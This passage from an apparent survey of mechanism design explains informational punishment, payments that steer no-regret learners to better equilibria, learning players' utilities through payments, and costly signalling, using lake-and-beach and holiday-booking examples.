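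Someone can also threaten to release information. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study people who can veto a new arrangement, such as firms that can insist on a trial instead of arbitration. Before deciding whether to veto, each firm gives its private information to a device that will publish a garbled version if anyone does. The other firms can't commit to ignoring what it publishes, so a veto changes how they behave at the trial. With a suitable device, everyone accepts arbitration and nothing is published. Balzer and Schneider show that the method also works when the proposer has private information, as in Myerson's problem.

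Both threats depend on beliefs about off-path choices, so an agent that obeys an empty threat may never learn that it was empty.

### Steering learners with payments

Payments can work similarly, as promises that the principal seldom has to keep. Suppose two friends each decide every weekend whether to go to the lake or the beach. The lake is worth 6 to each of them whatever the other does. The beach is worth 10 to each if both go and 0 to someone who goes alone. Each should choose the beach only if the other is more than 60% likely to be there, so friends who are used to the lake may keep going there indefinitely.

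A mediator can promise 6 to anyone who is alone at the beach, plus a bonus of 0.1 to anyone who goes there. Going to the beach is now worth 6.1 alone or 10.1 together, which is better than the lake whatever the other friend does. Once both have learned this, neither is alone at the beach, so the mediator pays only the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues use this method to steer no-regret learners. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned by sticking to the single best strategy throughout. A no-regret learner may play badly at first, but her average regret per round falls towards zero. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and many standard learning algorithms satisfy it.

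The bonus is necessary because without it the beach only ties with the lake when the other friend stays away, and an indifferent learner may never switch. A larger bonus steers the players faster but costs more, and one that is too small may be outweighed by their ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues choose the bonus so that the average payment and the average departure from the intended play are both at most 2√ε, where ε is proportional to the players' average regret, so both shrink to zero as the players learn. A fixed total budget would not be enough, because the players could stay with the worse outcome, without building up much regret, until the money became insignificant.

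To set the right promises, the mediator has to know what the friends like. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) notes that most earlier work on steering assumed she did. It shows that she can also use payments to find out, by varying what she offers and watching how behaviour changes. Without payments, she cannot learn the players' utilities unless she knows more about how they learn.

Yorulmaz and Başar combine the two tasks for games with several moves. Their mediator sees only how each round went. She learns how much better one choice is than another for each player, works out the best outcome for herself that the players would accept, and steers them to it with advice and payments. The number of rounds she needs to learn these differences to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε², which is close to the fewest possible.

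The players' departures from her advice, and her own shortfall from the best outcome, shrink roughly as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Average payments shrink roughly as T^(−1/8). So she needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the bounds on departures and shortfall, and about 256 times as many to halve the bound on payments. The method therefore suits software that plays a game many thousands of times much better than an assistant that books one holiday a year. It also assumes that the players keep a separate learning process for each situation the mediator labels for them, and have no regret within any of them.

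In all this work, the unknown preferences are the players' own, so paying the holiday agent would not solve its problem. But a payment by the principal can make her words more believable. Suppose h is between 0 and 40 and the agent ignores every request for the lake. If the principal had to pay a fee worth 1.8 to make the request, only principals with h above about 20.5 would do so. Their average h is about 30.3, which is just enough for the agent to book the lake. A principal whose h is 38 then gets a holiday worth 4.2 after the fee, instead of a gamble she values at 0.88.
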